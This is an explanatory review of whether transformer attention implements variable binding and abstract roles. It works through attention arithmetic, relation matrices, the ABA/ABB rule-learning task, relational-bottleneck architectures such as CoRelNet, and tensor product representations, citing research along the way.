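# Self-attention and variable binding: whether transformers reason with abstract roles

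## What is variable binding, and what does an attention layer compute?

Variable binding means temporarily attaching a value to a variable, so that a rule written for the variable applies to whatever value it currently has. For example, the rule x + 2 gives 9 when x = 7 and 32 when x = 30. Computer programs rely on binding throughout, and many cognitive scientists hold that human language and reasoning do too. Transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models, have no component designed for binding, but they do have attention layers, which compare tokens (words or pieces of words) and move information between them. Researchers disagree about whether this gives transformers variable binding or only something that resembles it.

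### Variables, roles and pointers

A hospital ward might have a rule to call the duty doctor in an emergency. "Duty doctor" is a variable, and the rota gives its value for tonight, Dr Shah. Because the rule does not name Dr Shah, nobody has to rewrite it when the shift changes. Referring to a person through something stored elsewhere is indirection. Reading the name off the rota is dereferencing, which means using a variable or a pointer to fetch the value it stands for.

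The same ideas appear in a program of three lines:

```
x = 5
y = x
print y
```

The first line binds the value 5 to x. The second gives y the value of x, and the third is a query for the value of y that doesn't mention 5. A computer running the program copies 5 into y at the second line. A reader with only the text has to trace y to x and then x to 5, which takes two steps of dereferencing. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on longer exercises of this kind. They explain that in ordinary computers, a variable serves as the address where a value is stored in memory. The machinery for calculation is separate from the particular values, so one addition circuit can work for every pair of numbers.

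Cognitive scientists often speak of roles and fillers instead. A role is an abstract place in a structure, and a filler is the particular thing that occupies it. In the fraction 3/7, for example, 3 fills the role of numerator and 7 fills the role of denominator. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and also explains why a network needs roles. Neural networks represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same total, because addition ignores order. The network has to record which animal is the subject and which is the object, a difficulty that cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

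*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) formally defines roles and fillers. A role decomposition turns a structure into a set of filler–role pairs. The string *aba* becomes {a/r₁, b/r₂, a/r₃}, where rᵢ is the role of being the i-th item. The set has no order, but the string can be rebuilt from it because the roles record each item's position. One filler may occupy several roles, as *a* does here. The tensor product representation, Smolensky's scheme for coding such sets as vectors, also lets a value bound to one variable act as a variable itself. The line y = x needs this, because x is what y refers to and also has a value of its own.

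### How to recognise a binding

A system can give correct answers without binding anything, for example by memorising them. Five marks of genuine binding recur in the literature:

- The system represents the variable in the same way whatever its value. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, count this invariance as a key property of symbol processing.
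- Any value can fill the variable. The psychologist Gary Marcus puts this in terms of operations: Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, requires that a copying operation be able to copy any input, familiar or not.
- The system can fetch the value through the variable. Here Yang and colleagues speak of indirection, with the content stored at a different location from the variable that points to it.
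- The binding can change, and quickly. Marcus borrows the case of a driver who nearly always parks in lot L but today used lot E. One occurrence is enough to send the driver to lot E in the evening, against a well-trained habit.
- Rules over variables apply to new values. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, illustrated this with the logical rule that leads from "P and Q" to "P". The rule depends only on the form of the expression, so it works just as well when P is itself a long compound expression.

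Experimenters rely most on the last of these, because memorisation cannot produce it. In a demonstration by Marcus, a person sees four inputs with their outputs: 1010 gives 1010, 0100 gives 0100, 1110 gives 1110 and 0000 gives 0000. Asked what 1111 gives, nearly everyone answers 1111, having taken the rule to be "output equals input". Yet 1110 fits the evidence equally well, since the last digit was 0 in every example. Marcus trained a standard network of the period, with a separate input unit for each digit, and it failed to extend the rule to 1111. He does not regard this as a fault in the learning algorithm, because the probability of a final 1 was zero in the examples and the network continued that pattern. People had instead adopted a rule about a variable, f(x) = x, and substituted a new value into it.

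A network can also have some of the marks of variable binding without the others. Marcus discusses networks that reserve one unit for each combination of role and filler, so that one unit is active when John is the subject of a sentence and another when John is the object. Such a network does bind, and its bindings change from sentence to sentence. But it cannot accept an arbitrary value, because it has no unit for a person the designer did not include. At the other extreme, Marcus points out, a network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection of strength 1 between them copies any number. The input unit serves as the variable, and its level of activity is the value. So a neural network can operate over variables in at least some simple cases, and determining whether a particular network does so requires looking at how it works.

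### One attention head, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector, called a state, for each token position. The state starts as a code for the token, and each layer reads the states and adds something to them. The running total at a position is its residual stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own settings. The layers between attention layers process each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. The model that Wu and colleagues trained has 12 layers with 8 heads each, a residual stream 512 numbers wide, and heads that work with vectors of 64 numbers.

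Write xᵢ for the state at position i. A head then does the following.

1. It multiplies each state by three matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The query specifies what the token looks for, the key is what other tokens match it by, and the value is what it hands over when matched. Training sets the matrices, which afterwards stay the same for every token and every text.
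2. It compares the query at position i with the key at position j by a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The score is sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). All the weights are positive and they add up to 1.
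4. It forms a weighted sum of the values, oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
5. It multiplies this sum by an output matrix W_O, which restores the full width, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. The new state is xᵢ + W_O oᵢ, plus whatever the other heads in the layer contribute.

The first four steps fit on one line:

oᵢ = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

In the language models discussed here, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the sums run over j ≤ i. Some models encode position in the states, and others adjust the queries and keys according to position. A head can therefore match tokens by position as well as by identity.

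For example, suppose the input is three tokens, *Anna Ben she*, and a head links a pronoun to a woman's name. The query for *she* has a dot product of 16 with the key for *Anna* and 0 with the other two keys. If the vectors have 64 numbers, the dot products are divided by 8, which gives scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of about 0.79 for *Anna* and 0.11 each for *Ben* and *she*.

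Now suppose that the values are only two numbers long: (10, 0) for *Anna*, (0, 10) for *Ben* and (0, 0) for *she*. The weighted sum at the position of *she* is about (7.9, 1.1), which is mostly *Anna*'s value with a little of *Ben*'s, even though *Ben*'s key did not match at all. A stronger match with *Anna* would reduce *Ben*'s share. With scores of 10, 0 and 0, the weight on *Anna* rises above 0.9999, though softmax never brings the others to exactly zero. If *Ben* instead scored 1.5 against 2 for *Anna*, the weights would be about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and the result would contain a large share of both names' values.

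The matrices in this calculation stay fixed while the model processes a text. Only its states change, so they must store any binding that holds for that text alone, such as "x is 5 in this program".

### A test case: ABA and ABB

Much of the research on binding in language models uses a task from developmental psychology, introduced in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus et al., 1999). Sixteen infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences". Half heard only sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and half heard only ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while a light flashed beside the loudspeaker. The experimenters measured how long each infant looked towards the light. Fifteen of the sixteen looked longer when a sentence broke the familiar pattern. The average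 looking time was 9.0 seconds for sentences that broke the pattern and 6.3 seconds for those that followed it.

Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. In the first set of sentences, some ABA strings also shared a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants, so infants might have learned that sequence instead of the ABA pattern. The second experiment used new syllables to remove this cue, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent sentences. Infants might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not. The last experiment therefore compared ABB with AAB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent sentences. In none of the experiments could infants have relied on which syllables tend to follow which, because the test syllables had never occurred in the training sentences.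 Marcus and his co-authors concluded that infants extract rules about placeholders, such as "the first item X is the same as the third item Y".

Two large replications have since failed to find the effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories with the original recordings and found no difference in looking time. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, pooled 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months from 30 laboratories, using new syllables that suit many languages. Their data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no effect on their own. They cite an earlier meta-analysis of 91 studies that found a small average effect, with wide variation between studies. The two replications are better evidence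 than the original experiments, which tested sixteen infants each, and the claim that seven-month-olds reliably learn such rules now looks doubtful. Visser and colleagues say the ability might appear only with certain stimuli or measures, and they do not think their result settles whether rule learning needs symbols.

None of this damages the task as a test for machines. Its logic depends on the unfamiliar items, whatever infants do with them, and a language model gives an explicit answer where an infant only looks towards a light. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the prompt holds two complete examples and the start of a third, all built from tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary:

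```
iac ilege iac
ptest yi ptest
ks ixe
```

The correct continuation is *ks*. If the two examples had followed ABB, it would have been *ixe*. Associations between particular tokens do not help, because the examples have no tokens in common. But the tokens come from the model's vocabulary, so the task tests a new arrangement of familiar items, not symbols that were absent from training.

The task can be described in two ways. In Smolensky's terms, the roles are the first, second and third places in a line, and the ABA rule requires the same filler in the first and third. Yang and colleagues treat A and B as the variables, so in the last line A has the value *ks* and B the value *ixe*. The descriptions are equivalent for a person solving the puzzle, but inside a model they could correspond to different vectors, one coding "third in its line" and another coding "the item that also came first".

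Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal vectors affect a model's output. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an internal activation (the output of a single head, for instance) from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. If copying an activation from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt changes the answer from *ks* to *ixe*, that activation helped cause the model's choice of rule.

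To complete the third line, the model has to detect that *iac* and *iac* are the same token while *iac* and *ilege* are not, and then bring *ks* to the end of the prompt. Attention makes the comparison with a dot product, which gives a graded similarity score, whereas a conventional program would test two symbols for identity and get a yes or a no. For retrieval, keys and values come from different matrices, so a head can find a token by its place in the pattern and deliver the token's identity.

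## Can a graded similarity score represent an abstract relation?

A table of similarity scores can show how the items in a sequence relate to one another without revealing what the items are. In the simplest case, each token is represented by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position assigned to that token and a 0 in the position of every other token in the vocabulary. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if they represent the same token and 0 otherwise.

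### The relation matrix

A relation matrix holds the scores between all pairs of items in an input, with rᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ in row i and column j. For one-hot tokens, the ABA and ABB patterns have these matrices:

```
 ABA          ABB
1 0 1        1 0 0
0 1 0        0 1 1
1 0 1        0 1 1
```

The sequences *iac ilege iac* and *ptest yi ptest* both have the matrix on the left, as does every other ABA sequence, because changing the tokens moves the 1s in the vectors without changing which vectors are equal. The diagonal is always 1 and the matrix is symmetric, so only three of the nine numbers matter, r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃. They are (0, 1, 0) for ABA, (0, 0, 1) for ABB, (1, 0, 0) for AAB, (1, 1, 1) for AAA, and (0, 0, 0) for three different tokens. There are no other possibilities.

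A network that reads only this matrix receives the same input for every ABA sequence. If it learns to label one correctly, it labels them all correctly, including sequences of tokens that never occurred in its training. But the matrix does not record that a sequence contained *iac*, so a network that has to produce the missing token must get it from another source.

### Similarity is not identity

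Language models represent tokens by embeddings, which are learned vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. Suppose that every embedding has length 1, so that each token has a similarity of 1 with itself, and that *cat* and *dog* have a similarity of 0.8. The matrices become:

```
 cat dog cat        cat dog dog
1.0 0.8 1.0        1.0 0.8 0.8
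0.8 1.0 0.8        0.8 1.0 1.0
1.0 0.8 1.0        0.8 1.0 1.0
```

The two patterns still differ, but the matrix now depends on the tokens. The three numbers for *cat dog cat* are (0.8, 1, 0.8). If *cat* and *brick* have a similarity of 0.1, the numbers for *cat brick cat* are (0.1, 1, 0.1), although the pattern is the same. If a network trained on sequences like *cat brick cat* learned to treat any score above 0.5 as a match, it would classify *cat dog cat* as AAA. A cut-off of 0.9 would fix this case but fail for two different tokens with a similarity of 0.95. To work for every pair, the cut-off has to be higher than the similarity between the two closest different tokens, including tokens the network was not trained on.

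Close scores also make the softmax weights closer to equal, as they did for *Anna* and *Ben*. When a head compares the third item of *cat dog cat* with the first two, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 for one-hot vectors. To reach 0.98 and 0.02, the scores for *cat* and *dog* must be multiplied by 20, but one-hot scores only by 4.

*Cat* and *dog* fail a test of identity just as clearly as *cat* and *brick* do, but a dot product can give the first pair a higher score. If embeddings vary in length, the dot product can even rank a different item above an identical one. For example, the vector (1, 0) scores 1 with itself and 2 with (2, 1).

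### What the query and key maps add

An attention head compares queries with keys instead of raw embeddings, so its learned query and key matrices determine which attributes affect the score. Suppose four numbers describe a picture, two for its shape and two for its colour. A red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0), a blue circle is (1, 0, 0, 1) and a red square is (0, 1, 1, 0). The dot product of the red circle with either of the others is 1, so it does not distinguish a match in shape from a match in colour. If both matrices keep only the first two numbers, the red circle scores 1 with the blue circle and 0 with the red square. This head then tests for sameness of shape, and another can do the same for colour using the last two numbers.

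The same method can separate *cat* from *dog*. Suppose *cat* is (0.89, 0.45, 0) and *dog* is (0.89, 0, 0.45), where the large first number reflects that both are pets. These vectors have a length of about 1 and a similarity of about 0.8. Matrices that drop the first number give *cat* a score of 0.2 with itself and 0 with *dog*, and scaling the matrices up turns these scores into 1 and 0. Training can thus bring a similarity score close to an identity test for the tokens in the training data, but this is not guaranteed for other tokens. For example, a new token with the vector (0, 0.45, 0.89) has a similarity of only 0.2 with *cat* before the matrices are applied, but afterward it scores as high with *cat* as *cat* does with itself.

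Separate query and key matrices also allow relations in which order matters. If both items go through the same map φ, then φ(x) · φ(y) = φ(y) · φ(x), so "7 is greater than 3" gets the same score as "3 is greater than 7". With two different maps, the query for a number x can be (x, 1) and the key for a number y can be (1, −y). Their dot product is x − y, which is 4 when x is 7 and y is 3, and −4 when they are swapped. The sign shows which number is greater, but the score is still graded, because comparing 7 with 6 gives only 1.

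### Which relations can inner products represent?

In *Approximation of relation functions and attention mechanisms*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2024) prove how far this approach extends when the maps are neural networks. "Inner product" is the general term for operations like the dot product.

With one shared map φ, inner products can approximate any continuous relation r that is symmetric and positive-definite, and no others. Positive-definite means that for any items x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. Inner products always meet this condition because the sum equals the squared length of Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ). Sameness, scored as 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones, also meets it. Difference, scored as 0 for identical tokens and 1 for different ones, is symmetric but not positive-definite. For two different tokens and the numbers 1 and −1, the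 sum is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so no shared map can produce those scores.

A query map and a key map can together represent any relation on a finite set of items. If an n-by-n table R holds the desired scores for n items, it can be factored as R = PᵀQ, and the columns of P and Q serve as the queries and keys. Each vector needs at most n numbers, and the maps can be linear if the items are one-hot. A vocabulary is finite, so this covers every relation between tokens. Altabaa and Lafferty suggest that relations in language may be regular enough to need far fewer than n numbers per vector.

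Exact sameness is an exception because its table, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, requires vectors of n numbers for n tokens. A head with vectors of 64 numbers, as in the model of Wu and colleagues, can therefore give exact 1s and 0s for at most 64 tokens. With a larger vocabulary, its scores can only approximate the table.

For items that vary continuously, such as images, two maps can approximate any continuous relation. The proof divides the space of items into small cells, uses a network to identify which cell an item falls in, and then applies the result for finite sets. The construction takes on the order of δ⁻ᵈ cells and δ⁻²ᵈ neurons, where δ is the cell width needed for the desired accuracy and d is the number of dimensions. With δ = 0.1, it takes about 100 cells and 10,000 neurons for two dimensions, and about 10¹⁰ cells and 10²⁰ neurons for ten. No method avoids this exponential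 growth if one can assume only continuity. The number of neurons needed falls sharply when the relation depends on only a few smooth features, as it does when items are compared on one attribute such as colour, because the exponent then depends on the number of features instead of the number of dimensions.

The theorem uses nonlinear maps, whereas a transformer's query and key matrices are linear. Altabaa and Lafferty point out that each state has already passed through a nonlinear network in the preceding layer, so the combination covers the same functions. They also prove that attention can retrieve the most relevant item in a context under any continuous ranking of relevance, provided the top item leads by a clear margin. The required scores are larger when the margin is smaller, as with *cat* and *dog*, and grow slowly with the number of items.

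All of these results establish that suitable maps exist, but not that training finds them, or finds them from few examples. The results are also too general to ensure that scores exclude information about individual items, because "any continuous relation" includes functions that ignore one of the two items. For example, if the key map gives every item the same vector, the score depends only on the query item and can equal its brightness.

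### The relational bottleneck

The argument that such comparisons favour abstraction comes from research on how people learn abstract concepts from few examples. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to later reasoning. Such a mechanism gives a system an inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency to learn some solutions rather than others. If a system passes on only whether pictures match, it represents an ABA sequence of dogs and cats the same way as one of planes and cars. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that large language models can solve some analogy problems as well as college students do, but only after training on far more text than a person meets in a lifetime.

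They state the principle in terms of information. A network receives items X = (x₁, …, x_N), compresses them into a representation Z, and predicts a target Y from Z. The ideal Z minimises I(X; Z) − βI(Z; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity carries about another, and β sets the balance between discarding detail and keeping what helps the prediction. A task is relational if the set of pairwise relations R = {r(xᵢ, xⱼ)} contains everything in X that helps to predict Y. For such a task, restricting the network to R leaves fewer solutions to search through, including a correct one.

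Whether the ABA task is relational in this sense depends on the form of the answer. A model needs only R to name the rule, or to choose the right completion from a row of candidates if R includes them. But in the version that Yang and colleagues give to language models, the model has to produce *ks*, which R does not contain.

The Compositional Relational Network, or CoRelNet, is an early and very direct test of the principle. Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, built it from three parts. An encoder turns each picture into a vector, dot products between all the vectors fill a relation matrix (with softmax applied to each row), and a small feedforward network reads the matrix and gives the answer. The pictures themselves go no further than the matrix. In one set of tasks, the networks trained on one family of shapes and then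 faced a new family. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the two objects the same? | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Do the outer two of three objects match? | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern, such as ABB? | 97.7% | 50.3% |
| Is the darker object on the left? | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Do colour and shape each match? (four possible answers) | 47.2% | 89.1% |

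On the row-matching task, which is closest to ABA and ABB, the transformer did no better than guessing. CoRelNet's result on colour and shape was weak because it has one score for each pair of objects, whereas the task requires two separate comparisons. In the left-right task, swapping the darker and the lighter object changes the correct answer but not the pattern of matches. CoRelNet answered almost perfectly from the matrix alone, so the sizes of the scores must have carried some information about the brightness of individual objects.

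Kerg and colleagues then altered the design. When they gave the final network the encoded pictures as well as the matrix, it generalised less well to new shapes. It also did worse when they replaced the plain dot product with one between two separately learned maps. Making the two maps equal would have recovered the plain version, but training did not produce equal maps. They attribute the plain dot product's advantage to its always scoring identical objects above different ones, which is true for vectors of equal length. When the shapes had coloured backgrounds that the network was supposed to ignore, even a trained encoder had difficulty and often needed strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages the use of unnecessary features. This difficulty again reflects the difference between similarity and identity, since two identical shapes on different backgrounds make pictures that are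 only similar.

Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, tested an even simpler bottleneck. The same encoder turns each of two pictures into a vector, and the network computes their similarity directly from the distance between the vectors. The comparison network instead passes both vectors to a feedforward network, which can combine them in any way. On pictures of shapes that varied in size and brightness, the distance-based network learned faster and generalized sooner to sizes and brightnesses outside the training range. It also learned to represent size and brightness along perpendicular directions, which the comparison network did not. In another test, each item had two features with 30 possible values each, giving 900 combinations. After training on 30 of them, the distance-based network was nearly perfect on the other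 870, while the comparison network was clearly worse.

In a second experiment, the network had to find the odd one out among six quadrilaterals. Five had the same shape in different sizes and rotations, and one had a displaced corner. This task is harder for people when the shapes are irregular, and it was also harder for the distance-based network. Campbell and Cohen compared this network with SimCLR, a standard method for learning image representations. A linear model explained 89% of the variance in shape regularity from the distance-based network's vectors, against 68% from SimCLR's. SimCLR's vectors were better for identifying the category of shape, with 92% accuracy against 86%. But the two networks differed in training signal as well as design, so the distance computation may not explain the whole contrast. The distance-based network also had an advantage in both experiments because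 the tasks were themselves about similarity.

### Does attention favour abstract relations?

The case for attention extends these findings from small, specially designed networks to transformers. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An attention head compares the items in its context by similarity.
2. Similarity scores can represent abstract relations, such as "the same as".
3. A network whose later stages receive only relations learns abstract rules from less data and applies them to new items.
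4. The later stages of a transformer receive the relations that attention computes, without the items themselves.
5. Therefore attention favours abstract relations.

Yang and colleagues are more cautious. They list the comparison of queries and keys among the transformer features that seem relevant to the symbol-like mechanisms they found. They add that transformers have no obvious strong bias towards relations, and they leave it to future work to determine what the comparison contributes.

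Attention compares items by similarity only in a loose sense. Queries and keys come from separately learned matrices, so a head can link a pronoun to a name as easily as it links a token to its own repetition. Separate query and key matrices also made CoRelNet generalise less well. Theorems by Altabaa and Lafferty support the claim that similarity scores can represent abstract relations, provided that training first separates tokens that resemble one another.

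Evidence from CoRelNet and from Campbell and Cohen supports the claim that a bottleneck helps, but other networks can learn sameness without one. A feedforward network with a single hidden layer can subtract each of two vectors from the other, keep the positive differences and add them up. The total is 0 only if the vectors are identical. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) proves that a network of this kind can represent equality, and tests trained networks on vectors absent from training. Whether a network finds such a solution depends partly on how it trains. According to *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), a feedforward network efficiently learns a general concept of same and different if training substantially changes its internal features. If those features barely change, the network needs exhaustive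 data and remains sensitive to irrelevant visual detail. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) replaced the dot product in a transformer with a small network. They conclude that dot products may make training more efficient but are unnecessary when the data are diverse enough.

The weakest premise is that a transformer's later stages receive relations without the items. In standard attention, the scores only determine how much of each value goes into the output, and the values come from the tokens. If the third item attends entirely to the earlier item that matches it, the head outputs the value of *iac* for *iac ilege iac* and the value of *ptest* for *ptest yi ptest*. The relation matrix is the same, yet the later layers receive different vectors. They don't receive the scores themselves either. Because the weights add up to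 1, a head whose values were all equal would give the same output whatever the scores were. Webb and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing standard attention as "contravening the relational bottleneck".

Content can also reach the next layer through the residual stream. Even if a head delivered only relations, the stream would still contain information about the token at that position, and the next layer could use both. The version of CoRelNet that received the encoded pictures as well as the matrix had a similar mix of inputs, and it generalised less well.

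A transformer can nevertheless learn a head that passes on a relation. If the value matrix keeps only a token's position, the output indicates a match with the first item in ABA and with the second item in ABB, whatever the tokens are. Yang and colleagues propose that some heads in the open language model Llama3-70B work this way, although their outputs still carry some information about the particular tokens. The Abstractor, a modified transformer, guarantees that the relation is separated from the tokens' content by using learned values that do not depend on that content. A standard transformer has no such guarantee, because training might produce many other value matrices.

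In *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2024) compared standard transformers with ones that also had attention heads designed to pass on relations. If ordinary heads already did this well, the added heads should make little difference. The relational heads choose which items to attend to in the usual way, but the message from item j to item i is r(xᵢ, xⱼ)W_r + sⱼW_s, where r is a list of comparisons on different learned attributes and sⱼ is a symbol that points to item j without fully describing it. A transformer with both kinds of head needed fewer examples than a standard one to learn visual tasks about relations. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs to classify, a model with six heads of each kind reached 89.7% accuracy with 6.0 million parameters, compared with 86.4% for a model with twelve ordinary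 heads and 7.1 million parameters.

The benefit for language is smaller. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, trained models on 10 million words and tested them on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical knowledge. The best model with relational heads scored 70.66%, compared with 68.16% for the best standard transformer. The gains were largest for structural matters such as subject-verb agreement. The two designs also differed in other ways, including weight initialization, so the relational heads may not account for the whole difference. When Brasoveanu and colleagues varied the proportions of the two kinds of head, average accuracy was highest with six of each and tended to fall as the relational share rose. Each relational head in these models replaced an ordinary one, and a language model needs the words themselves as well as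 the relations between them.

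## Does separating keys from values give a transformer pointers?

An attention head finds a token by its key and returns its value, roughly as a pointer leads from a name to content. How close the resemblance is depends on what a pointer has to do and what information the keys and values hold after training.

### What a pointer requires

Suppose that x = 5 and that y should depend on x. A program can copy the 5 into y, or it can make y a pointer to x. If x later becomes 8, the copy is still 5, while the pointer now leads to 8. Three conditions have to hold for this to work, and the first two are also marks of variable binding:

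- The name exists apart from the content.
- The name fetches the content, whatever the content is.
- The name is itself data. A program can store it, copy it to another place and use it there to fetch.

In attention, a query that matches the key at position j retrieves the value vⱼ, using the same arithmetic whatever vⱼ contains. But a computer following a pointer reads one location or reports an error. An attention head returns a blend of values even when no key matches its query, because its softmax weights always add up to 1.

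Separate key and value matrices allow keys to be independent of content, but whether they are in a particular model depends on its learned weights.

Treating a name as data takes more than one head. A head delivers values and never keys, so a name can travel only if some token's value contains it. A head in a later layer can then turn the delivered name into a query. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, set the weights of a modified transformer by hand so that it does this. In one task, the network has to infer a rule from one example and apply it to new symbols (the arrows replace the original separators):

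```
B C V D E   → D E V B C
F G V J K L → ?
```

The rule is to swap the phrases on either side of V, so the answer is *J K L V F G*. Before the network begins its answer, its earlier layers label every symbol with the phrase it belongs to. B, C, F and G get the label F1, and D, E, J, K and L get F2. One layer then finds the symbol that follows the arrow in the example, which is D, and fetches its label instead of the symbol itself. The next layer uses this label, F2, as a query to find the start of the phrase labelled F2 on the left side of the second line, and fetches J. The label meets all three conditions, since it is the same for *D E* and *J K L*, and the network fetches it, stores it and then uses it to fetch another symbol.

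### Lookup by content and lookup by address

A library shelf mark is an address that leads to whatever book is in that place. Asking for the red book about whales is a lookup by content, which needs no shelf mark but fails if someone gives the book a blue cover.

An attention head compares its query with keys computed from the tokens' states, so attention is often described as lookup by content, as in *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026). A key can also serve as an address, because a head can match tokens by position or by anything that earlier layers have added to their states.

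The hand-built network uses both methods. It matches on position to find the symbol before the current one, whatever that symbol is. It matches on the symbols themselves to label the phrases in *D E V B C*, so the D on the right of the arrow gets the same label as the D on the left.

After producing J, the network has to continue with K. One layer has already copied the preceding symbol into every position, so the position of K also holds a J. The network searches for the position whose preceding symbol is J and fetches the symbol there. It searches by content, but the key contains J and the value contains K. The same search would have found any symbol that followed J. In language models, the retrieval heads that Yang and colleagues describe fetch a token by its abstract role.

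### Tensor product representations

Smolensky's tensor product representation, from 1990, describes fetching by name in terms of vectors. It binds a filler f to a role r by their outer product, f rᵀ. This is a table of numbers in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of f times the b-th number of r. The representation of a whole structure is the sum of the tables for all its role–filler pairs. With keys as roles and values as fillers, the sum is

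M = Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ

Multiplying this table by a query q reads the memory:

M q = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼᵀ q) = Σⱼ (kⱼ · q) vⱼ

Reading a tensor product representation with a query returns the sum of the values, each multiplied by the similarity between its key and the query. An attention head computes the same sum, except that it first divides the similarities by √d and passes them through softmax.

For example, let x have the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 1), and let y have the key (0, 1) and the value (1, 3). The tables for x and y add up to M:

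```
   x          y          M
 2  0       0  1       2  1
 1  0   +   0  3   =   1  3
```

Multiplying M by the key for x gives M's first column, (2, 1), and multiplying M by the key for y gives its second column, (1, 3). This recovers both values exactly because the keys are orthogonal (their dot product is 0).

Now change the key for y to (0.6, 0.8). It still has length 1, but its dot product with the key for x is 0.6:

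```
   x            y              M
 2  0       0.6  0.8       2.6  0.8
 1  0   +   1.8  2.4   =   2.8  2.4
```

The key for x now retrieves (2.6, 2.8), which is the value of x plus 0.6 times the value of y. Because of this interference, the result is closer to the value of y, (1, 3), than to the value of x, (2, 1), so a system that chose the nearest stored value would answer with the value of y.

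The overlap doesn't destroy any information, however. The query (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the key for x and 0 with the key for y, so it retrieves (2, 1) exactly. Such a query exists for every key as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. If keys have 64 numbers, this condition can hold for at most 64 bindings. A head's separate query matrix could be trained to produce such queries, but the right query depends on which other keys are present, and the matrix is the same for every text.

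Softmax can also reduce interference. If we leave out the division by √d, the query (1, 0) scores 1 with x and 0.6 with y. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.60 and 0.40, and the result is (1.60, 1.80). If the query is ten times longer, the scores are 10 and 6, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the result is (1.98, 1.04), which is close to the value of x. Without softmax, a longer query would multiply the contributions of x and y equally, so the proportion of interference would stay the same. But with softmax, a short query retrieves a blend of values even when the keys are orthogonal, a case in which the plain sum doesn't mix them.

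M adds all the bindings together in a table of fixed size, whereas attention stores every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text. Attention links each key to its value by their shared position, so it doesn't need multiplication to bind them.

### Keys as roles, values as fillers

Dhayalkar extends this comparison to the whole transformer using vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for representing structures as vectors. These methods bind a role to a filler with an operation such as multiplying the two vectors number by number, which gives a vector of the same length instead of a table. They add bound pairs to represent a set and rearrange the numbers in a vector to represent order.

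In Dhayalkar's reading, keys encode roles such as subject and object, values encode the words that fill them, and a query specifies the role to look up. The attention weights perform a "soft" unbinding that retrieves a mixture of fillers instead of a single one. The residual stream holds the sum of many bound structures. The reading fits best when keys are nearly orthogonal, each query attends to few tokens, and normalization keeps the vectors on a consistent scale. Dhayalkar acknowledges that real models meet these conditions only partly. Their keys overlap, single heads often serve several functions, and attention can spread over many tokens. Dhayalkar's *Attention as Binding* is a conceptual synthesis, so its case rests on the algebra and on other researchers' findings.

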